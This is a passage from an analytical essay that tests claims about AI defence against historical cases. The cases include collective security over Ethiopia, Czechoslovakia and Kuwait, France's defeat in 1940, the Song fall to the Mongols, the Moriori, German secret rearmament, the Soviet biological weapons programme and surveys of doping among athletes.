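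These numbers depend on assumptions that often fail. The game has other equilibria, in which one particular party always acts and the rest rely on it, but identical parties who cannot communicate have no way to choose that party. Real governments can talk and are not identical, and one with far more at stake than the others may act whatever they do. The game also assumes that each party would gain more than it lost by acting. Strang concludes that no nation would risk war with Italy to defend Ethiopia. If so, each country stood to lose more than it gained by acting, although all of them together might have gained. In the game, the chance that anyone acts is then zero.

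The assumption that one volunteer is enough fits the canal, which Britain could have closed alone, but not oil, because any large producer that kept selling could undo the work of the rest. If an embargo needs five producers to join and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of doing so, it holds only about a third of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$). The Soviet and Romanian conditional offers were therefore reasonable, but if every producer makes the same offer, one of them still has to go first.

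A standing alliance can change this in several ways. Its members can agree beforehand who will do what, and joint training and shared bases make acting cheaper. A promise also makes doing nothing expensive, because a country that breaks it loses the trust of its other allies. If doing nothing costs a party $p$, the chance that nobody acts becomes

$$\left(\frac{c-p}{b}\right)^{n/(n-1)}.$$

With ten parties and $c/b = 0.5$, raising $p/b$ from 0 to 0.3 lowers the chance that nobody acts from 46 to 17 per cent. Once $p$ is larger than $c$, everyone acts. The Covenant was a promise of this kind, but a government faced very little penalty for breaking it when all the others were breaking it too.

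### Czechoslovakia, 1938–39

Czechoslovakia had more specific promises of help than Ethiopia and could do much more to defend itself. A 1925 treaty bound France to help it against a German attack. In 1935 the Soviet Union promised to help too, but only if France did so first. Czechoslovakia had one of the largest arms industries in Europe. It began fortifying its borders in 1935, and by September 1938 it had finished about 10,000 light pillboxes and more than 250 heavy blockhouses. When it mobilised that month, it put more than a million men under arms.

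Hitler was demanding the Sudetenland, a border region of about three million people, most of them ethnic Germans. Many of his senior officers feared that an invasion would bring in France and Britain. General Alfred Jodl testified at his trial after the war that Germany would have had only five regular and seven reserve divisions to hold its western border against about a hundred French ones. He had reasons to play down Germany's strength, but few historians doubt that the border was thinly held.

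France would not fight without Britain, and Britain had no treaty with Czechoslovakia. The Soviet Union had promised to help only if France did. On 30 September 1938, Britain, France, Germany and Italy signed an agreement at Munich that gave Germany the Sudetenland. Czechoslovakia took no part in the conference, and its government accepted the terms because the alternative was to fight alone. The country lost most of its fortifications without using them. Poland and Hungary then took pieces of its territory, although Germany would attack Poland next. On 15 March 1939, German troops occupied the rest of the Czech lands, and Slovakia became a German client state.

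The fortifications might not have held for long. Germany's annexation of Austria six months earlier had exposed Czechoslovakia's lightly defended southern border, and about a fifth of Czechoslovakia's people were German speakers whose loyalty the army could not count on. But the country only needed to hold out while its allies attacked Germany from the west, and the allies had decided not to attack.

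Germany took Czechoslovakia's weapons as well as its territory. Hitler told the German parliament in April 1939 that his forces had seized 1,582 aircraft, 469 tanks, 2,175 field guns and more than a million rifles. Germany also took the factories, which went on building tanks for the German army. When Germany invaded France in May 1940, more than 300 of its roughly 2,500 tanks were Czech models, and three of its ten armoured divisions relied heavily on them. Erwin Rommel commanded one of those divisions, which was among the first to cross the Meuse.

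When a coalition abandons a member and the enemy captures that member's strength intact, the coalition's loss is also the enemy's gain. If the coalition has 10 units of strength and the enemy has 8, losing a member with 2 units leaves the coalition with 8 and the enemy with 10. The rule of thumb that good actors have more resources therefore depends on those resources staying on their side.

Defenders of the Munich agreement argue that it gave Britain a year to build the fighter aircraft and chain of radar stations it needed in 1940. This is a serious argument about Britain's survival, but Germany also rearmed during that year, partly with Czechoslovakia's weapons. The benefit to the coalition as a whole is much more doubtful, and the delay plainly did not help the Czechs.

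### Ukraine's assurances

Ukraine inherited a large part of the Soviet nuclear arsenal in 1991, although Russia kept operational control of the weapons. Ukraine gave them up under a settlement that included security assurances from Russia, Britain and the United States, set out in the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994. The three powers promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it, but they did not promise to fight for it. Their main duty if Ukraine was attacked was to go to the United Nations Security Council, where Russia has a veto, and this duty applied only to nuclear attacks or threats. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in February 2022.

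No state sent troops to fight on Ukraine's side, partly because Russia has nuclear weapons. But the United States and European countries sent large amounts of arms, money and intelligence, which is roughly the help Haile Selassie had asked for and not received. Ukraine kept its government and its capital. This fits the game quite well, because a government gives up far less by sending weapons than by going to war, so more governments do it.

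The war was still going on at the end of November 2026. Soha's *Nga – Ukraine* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, reports, citing Reuters, that Russia controlled about 20 per cent of Ukraine. According to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine Is Ready for a Front-Line Ceasefire. What Stands in the Way?* (2026), President Volodymyr Zelensky was ready to stop fighting along the existing front line without recognising Russia's annexations. Russia was demanding more territory and opposed a European security force in Ukraine. Zelensky was also negotiating new security guarantees with American and European officials, so the strength of such promises was again a central issue.

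Ukraine is a mixed case. The assurances it received did not deter the invasion, and the majority that condemned the invasion has not reversed it. But unlike Ethiopia, Ukraine then received help that made a difference.

### Kuwait, 1990–91

Collective defence has sometimes worked, which is the best reply to these cases. Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990 and soon announced its annexation. The Security Council condemned the invasion the same day, imposed a nearly complete trade embargo four days later, and authorised force in November. A coalition of more than thirty countries, with about half a million American troops, began bombing in January 1991 and drove Iraq out by the end of February after a ground campaign of about 100 hours.

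Kuwait and Ethiopia were both weak states that a stronger neighbouring power attacked and annexed, and in both cases nearly every government agreed on who was to blame. The largest difference was that in 1990 one country, the United States, had both the means and a strong reason to act. Iraq and Kuwait together held about a fifth of the world's known oil reserves, and Iraqi troops now stood on the border of Saudi Arabia, which had even more. The United States could have defeated Iraq without most of its partners. In terms of the game, the players were not identical, and everybody knew which one would volunteer.

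Acting against Iraq was also unusually easy for a war of that size. Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Saudi Arabia provided bases, and allies paid about $54 billion of the roughly $61 billion that the war cost the United States. The Cold War was ending, so the Soviet Union, which had armed Iraq for years, voted to authorise force instead of vetoing it. In 1935, by contrast, Britain and France were worried about Germany and wanted Italy on their side.

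The Kuwaiti case also gives some reason to doubt that oil sanctions would have saved Ethiopia. The embargo on Iraq was far stricter than the one on Italy, and most of the world's governments took part. It cut off nearly all of Iraq's oil income, yet after more than five months Iraq had not withdrawn from Kuwait. Many people at the time wanted to give the sanctions longer, and nobody can know whether they would have worked.

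Kuwait's own forces collapsed within about two days. The coalition then needed almost seven months to free the country, about as long as Italy took to conquer Ethiopia. That was soon enough for Kuwait, because its government had escaped to Saudi Arabia and most of its people were still alive.

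## When the defender had equal or better weapons and lost

Britain and France gave way over Czechoslovakia in 1938, but they declared war when Germany invaded Poland in September 1939. By May 1940, they and their allies had about as many soldiers in the west as Germany and considerably more guns and tanks. Germany attacked on 10 May, and France signed an armistice six weeks later, on 22 June.

### France in 1940

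Germany and the Allies each had about 3.3 million men in the west. Historians count the equipment differently, mainly because they disagree about which reserves to include, but these figures are typical:

| | Germany | Allies |
|---|---|---|
| Guns | 7,378 | about 14,000 |
| Tanks | 2,439 | 3,254 (France only) |
| Army vehicles | 120,000 | 300,000 (France only) |
| Single-engine fighters | 836 | 1,106 |
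| All front-line combat aircraft | about 3,500 | fewer than 2,935 |

The French tanks were often better as well as more numerous. South of the town of Sedan, one heavy French tank took 140 hits and still knocked out 13 German tanks. Germany's main material advantage was in the air, where it had six times as many medium bombers as France. May (2000) argues in *Strange victory* that the German forces were measurably inferior overall and that Germany's top generals all thought attacking France was a gamble that would probably fail.

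The French commander, Maurice Gamelin, expected the main attack to come through central Belgium. The Maginot Line, a chain of fortifications, protected the border with Germany, and the French command thought the wooded hills of the Ardennes to its north would hold up an army for about two weeks. Gamelin therefore planned to send his best mobile troops into Belgium, and took the Seventh Army out of his general reserve to go further, to Breda in the Netherlands. HistoryNet's *The Blitzkrieg Legend* calls these advances brilliant manoeuvres for the wrong side. Germany had placed seven of its ten armoured divisions opposite the Ardennes.

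The French had been warned about the Ardennes. In a 1938 exercise, a French general estimated that German troops could reach the Meuse in 60 hours, and in 1940 they took 57. Ten days before the attack, the French military attaché in Switzerland reported that the Germans would attack between 8 and 10 May, mainly at Sedan. French pilots then saw long columns of vehicles in the hills, but Gamelin's staff assumed the columns were part of a secondary attack. At one point the German traffic jam was about 250 km long, while French bombers were attacking targets in northern Belgium.

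Most of the soldiers defending Sedan were reservists over 30 from the 55th Infantry Division. They had spent months building bunkers, many still unfinished, and had done little training. The army locked up one lieutenant for 15 days for ordering firing practice with an anti-tank gun in a quarry.

On 13 May, German aircraft bombed the French positions for eight hours. The bombs caused only 56 casualties and destroyed no bunkers by direct hits. But they cut the telephone cables, most of which lay in the open, and many gunners fled. German infantry then crossed the Meuse in rubber boats. That evening a false report of German tanks near Bulson set off a panic, and much of the division ran, about twelve hours before the first German tank crossed the river.

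During those twelve hours, the German troops across the river had almost no heavy weapons. The French division's commander, General Lafontaine, had two infantry regiments and two tank battalions for a counter-attack. He had a plan by eight in the evening, but he waited for his superior to order the attack and issued his own orders only at five the next morning. The first French tanks reached the ridge at Bulson 17 hours after the original order to advance, a few minutes behind the Germans. A stronger armoured force arrived later, but its commander also hesitated.

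A few days later, Rommel's division covered 48 km in 24 hours. If a counter-attack takes 17 hours to arrive, an enemy moving at that speed is already 34 km further on. German tank crews had radio receivers, and German officers could change their plans without asking permission. Most French tanks had no radio, and Gamelin preferred telephones and couriers because he feared the enemy would listen in. France also spread much of its armour among the infantry. New York Journal of Books' *Blitzkrieg*, a review of a history of the campaign, reports that French tanks could have stopped the advance on several occasions if they had been grouped together as Germany's were.

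Churchill flew to Paris on 16 May and asked where the strategic reserve was. By his account, Gamelin answered that there was none. Four days later German tanks reached the English Channel, cutting off the best Allied armies in Belgium. The British evacuated most of their own troops and many French ones from Dunkirk, without their heavy equipment. About sixty French divisions fought on along the Somme and Aisne rivers in June, but by then Germany was much stronger.

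### French weakness or German luck

For decades, many people thought France lost because its society was rotten. StrategyPage's *Book Review* traces this view to Marc Bloch, a historian of the Middle Ages who served as a staff officer in 1940 and wrote *Strange Defeat* soon afterwards. Bloch criticised French society, but he also thought the generals worked at the pace of an earlier war, and the events at Sedan fit that second criticism very well.

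May inverted the title of Bloch's *Strange Defeat* because he thought the German victory was harder to explain than the French defeat. Publishers Weekly's review of *Strange Victory* reports that he rejects both moral decay and military ineffectiveness as causes of the defeat. According to the University of Sydney's *Ernest May, ‘Strange Victory’*, he thinks the Allies' main error was to misunderstand Germany's intentions; they had prepared competently, but for a different attack from the one Germany made.

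Germany nearly made the attack the Allies were expecting. Its first plan was a push through central Belgium, into the strongest Allied forces. In January 1940, a German aircraft carrying papers about this plan made a forced landing in Belgium. Meanwhile, the army high command kept rejecting General Erich von Manstein's proposal to attack through the Ardennes and withheld his memoranda from Hitler. Manstein's staff got the idea to Hitler in February. If Germany had attacked in autumn 1939, as Hitler first wanted, the campaign would probably have gone very differently.

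The fighting in Belgium also supports May's argument. At Hannut, on 12 and 13 May, French tank crews knocked out about 160 German tanks and lost 105 of their own, although the Germans held the field afterwards and repaired many of theirs. Two days later, a Moroccan division of the French army repelled a German armoured attack at Gembloux. If French soldiers had generally lacked the will to fight, they should have collapsed there too. *The Blitzkrieg Legend* (Frieser, 2013) likewise argues that both countries had solid military systems and sound plans, and differed in how they carried them out.

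German planners relied on a judgment about the French command as well as on luck. When they rehearsed the attack in war games, the intelligence officer Ulrich Liss played that command as slow to react. The plan depended on this weakness, and Liss had judged it correctly.

America's *Strange Victory* calls May's account misleading because it leaves out the political struggle among French leaders. That struggle seems to explain the armistice better than it explains the breakthrough. The Dutch government continued the war from exile. A French government could have done the same from North Africa, with a large fleet and an empire still under its control.

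Both explanations weaken the premise that better weapons bring victory. If France was weak internally, counts of its guns and tanks overstated its strength. If it was unlucky, its equipment did not save it from defeat in a single month. The explanations differ on how likely that defeat was. May's account suggests that the Allies would usually have won in 1940, while the older account suggests that another German attack would have exposed the same weaknesses. France recovered its independence in 1944 only because Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States were still fighting.

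### Song China and the Mongols

Song China fought the Mongols for more than forty years before it fell, so surprise cannot explain its defeat. From 1127 the Song dynasty ruled only southern China, but it was still among the richest states in the world, with tens of millions of people and a large overseas trade. It founded a permanent navy in 1132, which had about 52,000 men by 1237. Also in 1132, Song troops became the first on record to use the fire lance in battle. This was a tube of gunpowder on a pole, and an ancestor of the gun. By the thirteenth century, Song workshops were making iron-cased bombs.

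The Song were defenders for most of the war, but they were partly to blame for it. In 1234 they helped the Mongols destroy the Jin dynasty, which ruled northern China, and then sent an army to take northern cities for themselves. The Mongols used this as a reason to invade. Their cavalry was much better, since southern China has little pasture for horses, but it was of limited use among the region's rivers, rice fields and walled cities. In 1259 the Mongol ruler Möngke died while besieging the mountain fortress of Diaoyucheng, and his army withdrew.

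His brother Kublai solved the problem by acquiring what the Mongols lacked. Liu Zheng, a Song general who had defected in 1261, advised him to build a navy and take Xiangyang. Xiangyang and its twin city, Fancheng, guarded the Han River, which leads into the Yangtze and the centre of Song territory. According to Chinese chronicles, the Mongols built 5,000 ships and trained 70,000 men to fight on water. The numbers may be inflated, but the fleet was large enough to close the river.

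The siege began in 1268. The Mongols built forts around the two cities and used the new ships to block supplies by water. Several Song relief forces failed to get through. In 1272, about 3,000 volunteers broke the blockade in small boats carrying salt and cloth, but they could not keep the route open. Traditional histories accuse the chief minister, Jia Sidao, of hiding the danger from the emperor. The accusation deserves some caution because the historians needed someone to blame. Still, five years was plenty of time for a rich state with a strong navy to organise a larger relief effort.

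Kublai also asked his nephew Abaqa, who ruled Persia, for siege engineers. Abaqa sent two, Ismail and Ala al-Din, who built counterweight trebuchets. These used a heavy weight dropping on one end of a long beam to throw much heavier stones than the Chinese machines, which relied on teams of men pulling ropes. The Mongols took Fancheng early in 1273 and massacred its defenders. They then turned a trebuchet on Xiangyang, and its commander, Lü Wenhuan, surrendered in March.

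Lü joined the Mongols and helped persuade other commanders along the Yangtze, several of them his relatives, to surrender too. The Song capital fell in 1276. Zhang Shijie, the admiral who kept fighting, had earlier defected from the Mongols to the Song. In 1279 he anchored about a thousand ships at Yamen, on the southern coast, and chained them together so that nobody could flee, which also left them unable to manoeuvre. A smaller Mongol fleet cut them off from fresh water and destroyed them, and the last Song emperor, a young boy, drowned.

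The Song case is a weaker example of better weapons failing than the French one. By the 1270s, the Mongols ruled northern China and had Chinese ships, sailors and generals. The Song probably had the better navy in 1260, but they had not won the war by the time the Mongols caught up, and they no longer had a decisive advantage at Xiangyang ten years later.

### Biddle's theory of force employment

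The political scientist Stephen Biddle, who published *Military Power* in 2004, offers a general explanation for upsets like these. He thought the study of war rested on weak evidence. According to The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016), he sorted theories of victory into three groups, based on numbers, technology or "force employment", meaning an army's doctrine and tactics.

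Biddle starts from the fact that weapons have been so lethal since about 1900 that massed troops crossing open ground are likely to die. Armies survived by developing what he calls the modern system. Soldiers spread out, use cover and move in small groups while others fire to keep the enemy's heads down. Infantry, tanks and artillery protect one another. Defenders arrange their positions in depth, so that an attacker who breaks the first line meets another, and keep reserves behind the front to send to the point of attack.

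A simple example shows why how an army uses its forces should matter more than the quality of the weapons. Suppose two armies of 1,000 soldiers each come under fire from weapons that can only hit people in view. One army leaves 800 soldiers exposed, and the other leaves 100. If the enemy's weapons improve from hitting half of the exposed soldiers to hitting all of them, the first army loses another 400 soldiers and the second loses another 50. Biddle therefore expects technology to have a large effect when one side uses its forces badly, and a much smaller one when both use them well.

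He tested the theory with statistics, case studies and computer simulations. Measures such as national income, population and military spending predicted the winners of twentieth-century wars little better than a coin toss. Two of his cases were battles that went against what numbers or technology would predict. In March 1918, German infantry broke through British trenches with very few tanks, although most people thought machine guns had made this almost impossible. In July 1944, British forces in Normandy attacked with more than 1,000 tanks after raids by about 2,000 bombers, but a deep German defence stopped them within a few miles.

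The third case was the 1991 war against Iraq, in which American-led forces lost very few soldiers. Many people credited advanced technology. Biddle argues that the technology was so effective because Iraqi units had dug poor positions and failed to post lookouts. In simulations of one tank battle, correcting these mistakes sharply raised American losses, even though the Americans still had their advanced equipment.

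Horowitz and Rosen (2005), in *Evolution or Revolution?*, called Biddle's book *Military Power* a major contribution to the study of military power, but reviewers interpreted its main claim differently. One review, also titled *Military Power* (2005), says that Biddle gives doctrine as big a role as numbers and technology, which is a weaker claim than saying that doctrine matters most. Another review points out that he leaves out guerrilla and nuclear war. His theory also begins around 1900, so it can explain the Song defeat only by analogy.

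The evidence is also limited, because the large datasets on battles do not directly record how well armies used cover or reserves. Biddle could therefore test his theory statistically only through its indirect implications. His case studies examine tactics, but there are only three. Hindsight can also distort judgements about skill, because it is easy to conclude that a defeated army must have used its forces badly. Biddle reduces this risk by listing in advance what a well-run army should do. By that list, the French defence at Sedan had serious faults that an inspector could have found before the battle. A French report in March 1940 had already called the defences there "entirely inadequate".

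The theory's most serious limitation is that it explains battles better than long wars. The Germans who broke through in March 1918 lost the war that November. The army that conquered France in 1940 surrendered five years later to countries that could field far more tanks, aircraft and soldiers. Superior resources therefore seem to help most when a defender survives long enough to use them. Britain did, largely because of the Channel, but France did not.

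### From invention to timely use

A new weapon protects nobody until a defender has adopted it in large numbers, trained people to use it, put it where the attack comes and decided in time to use it. Suppose that a defender starts with $r$ times the attacker's strength and keeps a share $d$ of it at each of these four steps, while the attacker keeps a share $a$. The defender's real advantage is then

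$$r\left(\frac{d}{a}\right)^4.$$

If a defender starts with twice the attacker's strength and keeps 70 per cent of its strength at each of four steps, while the attacker keeps 90 per cent, the defender ends up with about 0.73 times the attacker's strength. Real losses vary from step to step and affect one another, but the formula shows how moderate losses at several steps can cancel a two-to-one advantage.

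France's worst mistake was placing its best troops in Belgium, although they did well where they fought. After 13 May, it made decisions too slowly to correct this. Its problems with adopting radio had begun long before. Between 1923 and 1939, France spent only 0.15 per cent of its military budget on communications equipment, so it could have bought many more radios by buying slightly fewer tanks.

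Adoption was a bigger problem for the Song. In 1257 an official named Li Zengbo inspected the arsenal at what is now Guilin, near the southern frontier. He found 85 iron bombs, 95 fire arrows and 105 fire lances, and complained that this would not supply even a hundred men. He knew of workshops elsewhere that made one or two thousand bombs a month. In 1273, the year Xiangyang fell, Song engineers also learned to build counterweight trebuchets and, according to the dynasty's official history, improved on the design.

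Counting equipment can easily miss these failures. Zuckerberg compares the computing power that good and bad actors have at the start, but that comparison cannot show whether a hospital is slow to adopt AI defences or whether anyone there will respond to an alert.

At Pearl Harbor, the American defenders detected the Japanese attack by radar but did not act on the warning. The United States Army had placed a radar set on the north coast of Oahu, the island where the fleet was based. Shortly after seven in the morning on 7 December 1941, two privates using it detected a large group of aircraft more than 130 miles away. They telephoned the officer on duty, who was new to the job and was expecting American bombers from California. He told them not to worry about it, and the first bombs fell less than an hour later.

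## When one side kept the rules and the other did not

France and the Song had good weapons but used them badly or too late. Other defenders got into trouble because they kept a rule that their opponents ignored. These cases bear on the third premise of the claim about AI, that restraint does not handicap the people who practise it. In Alexander's story, Dr. Good loses to Dr. Amoral because testing takes time. A rule can also harm a defender by forbidding it to fight back or by letting it believe that a rival has disarmed.

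### The Moriori of the Chatham Islands

The Moriori lived on the Chatham Islands, about 770 km south-east of mainland New Zealand. After a period of fighting between tribes, a chief named Nunuku-whenua forbade killing. His people kept this law for 24 generations, according to Davis and Solomon's article on the Moriori in the online encyclopedia Te Ara. The law worked well as long as everyone on the islands accepted it.

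In late 1835, about 900 people from two Māori tribes, armed with muskets, arrived on a British ship. They had heard that the islands were attractive to settle and that the Moriori would offer little resistance, according to the historical account in New Zealand's *Moriori Claims Settlement Act 2021*. The voyage had left them weak, and the Moriori fed them and nursed them back to health. When the newcomers' intentions became clear, about 1,000 Moriori men met to decide what to do. The younger men wanted to fight and argued that they outnumbered the newcomers two to one. The elders answered that Nunuku's Law was a covenant with their gods, and they prevailed. After the men had gone home to their villages, the newcomers attacked them.

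The invaders killed around 300 people, about a sixth of the population, and enslaved the survivors. Moriori elders recorded 1,561 deaths between 1835 and 1863, including deaths from diseases that Europeans had brought. The islands had at least 2,000 Moriori before Europeans came, 101 in 1862 and 31 in 1901. In 1870 a New Zealand court awarded more than 97 per cent of the land to the Māori claimants. The Moriori survived, and 738 people gave Moriori as their tribe in the 2013 census.

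The Moriori and the government agreed on the account in the Act. Ngāti Mutunga o Wharekauri, a tribal body that traces its descent from the invaders, questioned the account's accuracy, but the committee that examined the *Moriori Claims Settlement Bill* for the New Zealand Parliament considered it accurate.

Nobody knows whether fighting would have saved the Moriori. They had not fought a war for centuries, and the invaders had guns and recent experience of using them. But obeying their law removed whatever chance they had, and their reputation for peacefulness seems to have helped attract the invasion. Few rules are this strict. Most arms agreements let their members defend themselves, and AI companies' rules for their models also allow defensive uses, although they sometimes hinder defenders too.

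### German rearmament, 1919–35

In 1919 the Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's army to 100,000 men and banned conscription, tanks and an air force. The Inter-Allied Control Commission, a group of Allied officers in Berlin, inspected factories and barracks to check that Germany complied. *Long-Term Deception* (Gordon, 2018) follows the German air force through the next twenty years and finds that successive German governments deceived the Allies about it almost continuously.

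The deception began with a private businessman, the Dutch aircraft maker Anthony Fokker, who smuggled 120 fighters and 400 engines to the Netherlands by train and left a few airframes behind for the inspectors to find. The German defence ministry set up a liaison office that obstructed the inspectors, and when they reached a site, the people there had often been warned. German officials were shocked that the Allies had allowed such an office. The commission carried out more than 800 inspections in six weeks in autumn 1924, but it also spent time on false rumours, including one about baby carriages that could be reassembled as machine guns.

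The most important work took place in the Soviet Union, where the commission could not go. War on the Rocks' *Sowing the Wind* explains that General Hans von Seeckt, who commanded the German army from 1920 to 1926, wanted to work with the only other European state equally hostile to the post-war order. The two governments made secret military agreements in 1922. The University of Notre Dame's *Historian offers first deep dive into secret German Soviet alliance* reports that hundreds of Germans went to the Soviet Union, which received money and technical expertise in return.

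German pilots trained and German engineers tested aircraft at Lipetsk, south of Moscow. The German army formally discharged its officers before they left and took them back afterwards, and some aircraft flew there disguised as mail planes. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) mentions in passing that German and Soviet units practised with conventional and chemical weapons at Tomka, on the Volga.

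To pay for all this, the defence ministry asked parliament for more money than it needed for items such as parts and labour, then diverted the excess. Later a secret "blue" budget of 10 million marks paid for airfields. Under the Nazis, the military budget that Germany published in 1936 was about 340 million marks, while the real one, which officials called the "black" budget, was over three billion.

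Other governments had good evidence of cheating early. In December 1926 the Manchester Guardian reported on the German army's dealings with the Soviet Union, and the politician Philipp Scheidemann denounced them in the German parliament. The Allies withdrew their inspectors on 31 January 1927. In its final report, the inspection commission concluded that Germany had never intended to disarm and had done everything it could to frustrate inspection. But the commission had no single piece of conclusive proof, and Gordon writes that the report apparently made no impression in London or Paris. After that the Allies relied on military attachés, whose travel Germany controlled, and Germany built its new airfields where attachés seldom went.

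*Spying on the Reich*, a New York Journal of Books review of a book on intelligence in this period, reports that statesmen ignored good information because it did not suit their preferred policies. Bennett (1979), in *German Rearmament and the West, 1932-1933*, also blames fears and rivalries among Western governments, especially at the disarmament conference of those years. Both explanations fit the events of 1927 better than ignorance does.

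In March 1935 Hitler announced that Germany had an air force and was bringing back conscription. German officials then began to exaggerate the air force's strength. They flew over crowds in transport planes painted to look like new bombers and in fighters that did not yet have suitable weapons. They also let the American aviator Charles Lindbergh tour their factories, and he told Allied officials that military action against Germany would be foolhardy. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, took this assessment to Munich in 1938. British estimates of the German air force had gone from much too low to much too high within months.

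The Versailles limits applied to Germany and left Britain and France free to arm as much as they liked. They chose not to, because rearming was expensive and voters dreaded another war, so honesty alone does not explain their defeat. Germany's secret programme gave it a core of trained pilots and tested designs from which it could expand very fast after 1933. The programme did not win the campaign of 1940 by itself, since by then the Allies had at least as many tanks and guns. Enforcing the Versailles limits would have prevented Germany's head start, but the Allies did not do so even when their inspectors told them Germany was breaking the limits.

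### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union both agreed to a ban on biological weapons, but only the United States kept to it. On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon had announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme. The country destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities. Britain, which no longer had such weapons either, proposed a treaty to ban them everywhere.

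The British draft of the Biological Weapons Convention allowed for on-site inspections. According to Leitenberg (2014), *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, American and Soviet negotiators took this out, along with a ban on research. Governments signed the convention on 10 April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. Its members promised not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but nobody had the right to inspect their sites.

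At the end of 1971, a few months before signing, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own biological weapons programme, which dated from 1928. It wanted to use the new techniques of genetic engineering. Much of the work went to Biopreparat, an organisation that the government created in 1974 and presented as civilian. Biopreparat and the ministries of defence, agriculture and health together ran 40 to 50 research, development and production sites. At least seven or eight were reserve factories, ready to start production if a major war with the United States seemed near. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the workforce peaked at 25,000 to 32,000 people, although it counts only 20 to 30 institutions.

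Very few of these people knew the purpose of the whole programme. Even managers at Biopreparat lacked the clearances to learn how the leadership made its decisions, and Zilinskas points out that the official documents are still secret. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who wrote the standard history of the programme, could not establish why the Soviet Union wanted the weapons or whom it meant to use them against. The scientists may be part of the explanation. Soviet biology had fallen behind, and Zilinskas argues that leading biologists appealed to military needs to get money for genetic engineering.

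Another possibility is that Soviet leaders thought the Americans were cheating too. From 1965, the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological weapons. They kept doing so after Nixon's announcement, and a double agent falsely told the Soviet Union that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. Nixon's National Security Council learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and concluded that the false messages had not affected the decision to break the treaty.

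Western governments had suspicions but little proof. In 1979 an accident at a military site in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. When the United States asked whether the Soviet Union was breaking the convention, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Experts argued about the cause for more than a decade, and nobody could settle the matter without a right to inspect.

The proof came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain. He had directed one of Biopreparat's four main institutes, according to CISSM (2019), a security research centre at the University of Maryland. He revealed that the programme was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated, FAS reports. Ken Alibek, the deputy director of Biopreparat, defected in 1992 and provided much more detail.

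The United States and Britain formally asked the Soviet government to end the programme in March 1990. Between May 1990 and July 1991, their leaders and officials raised it with Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times. Gorbachev denied the programme existed, although Politburo documents show he knew about it. Leitenberg adds that the Soviet military routinely lied to Gorbachev too, and that he was losing control of the country.

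Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme in violation of the treaty. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* dates the official acknowledgement, and his order to dismantle the programme, to April. But the officers who had run it kept their jobs. Under American and British pressure, Russia agreed in September 1992 to let foreigners into its military laboratories, then dragged out the talks over access until they ended in 1996. Western aid opened up the Biopreparat and agricultural sites, which turned to civilian work. Three defence ministry laboratories were still closed to foreigners when Leitenberg wrote in 2014, and Russian officials had gone back to denying that the offensive programme had ever existed.

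Verification failed completely in this case. The largest biological weapons programme in the world ran for about fifteen years under a treaty that banned it, and outsiders learned its size only because an insider left. It is much less clear whether the case shows that restraint leads to defeat. The Soviet Union never used the weapons it built under this programme in a war, and having them did not prevent its collapse in 1991. The United States could still deter or answer an attack with nuclear weapons, so giving up biological ones weakened it only slightly. The Soviet delivery systems also could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska, though Europe and China were within range and would have been in much more danger.

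The Soviet military never used the weapons, but this is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it was preparing for a major war that never came. If that war had come, the convention's honest members would have faced a danger whose size they had badly underestimated.

### Doping at the 2011 athletics championships

Secret weapons programmes are too rare for anyone to calculate what share of them inspectors catch. Sport is less important, but many competitors are bound by the same rule and tested regularly, and there has been at least one serious attempt to measure how many cheat.

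Testers took samples from 440 athletes at the August 2011 World Championships in Athletics in Daegu, South Korea, and two were positive. *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (Ulrich, Pope and colleagues, 2018) estimates that 43.6 per cent of athletes at the championships had knowingly doped in the past year, based on a survey of 1,203 of them.

The researchers used a method that protects each person who answers. Each athlete thought of somebody whose birthday they knew. If the birthday fell between the 1st and the 10th of a month, the athlete answered whether that person was born in the first half of the year. Otherwise, the athlete answered the question about doping. The researchers saw only a "yes" or "no" and could not tell which question the athlete had answered.

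They could still work out the total. About 67.1 per cent of athletes should have received the doping question, and about half of the other 32.9 per cent should have said yes. If $\lambda$ is the share of all athletes who said yes, then the share who doped is

$$\pi = \frac{\lambda - 0.329 \times 0.5}{0.671}.$$

An estimate that 43.6 per cent of athletes had doped corresponds to about 45.7 per cent answering yes. Roughly 16 of those percentage points come from answers about birthdays and the rest from answers about doping.

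The method depends on people following the instructions, but some athletes answered so fast that they may have just pressed "yes" on every screen. When Ulrich and colleagues removed the fastest 30 per cent or more, the estimate fell to about 30 per cent, which they treat as a minimum.

Andrea Petróczi, who had worked on the original survey, later doubted it. The athletes in Daegu had also answered a second survey, in which they read five statements, four about birthdays and one about doping, and reported only how many were true. *Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) estimated from these answers that 21.2 per cent had doped, with an uncertainty range of about 10 to 33 per cent, and that almost a third had not followed the instructions. Most other surveys of elite athletes give figures between 0 and 25 per cent, and Petróczi and colleagues warn against assuming that a higher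 number must be nearer the truth.

Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*, replied that the second method gives implausible estimates. When researchers used it at the Pan-Arab Games later in 2011 to ask about vitamins and other supplements, it gave an estimate of 8.6 per cent, whereas other studies of elite athletes find around 70 per cent. Ulrich and colleagues suspect that people lost count of the true statements. A model that allows for this gives an estimate of 36.7 per cent from the same Daegu answers. The supplement result is a strong objection to the second method, but it does not prove that the first survey was right.

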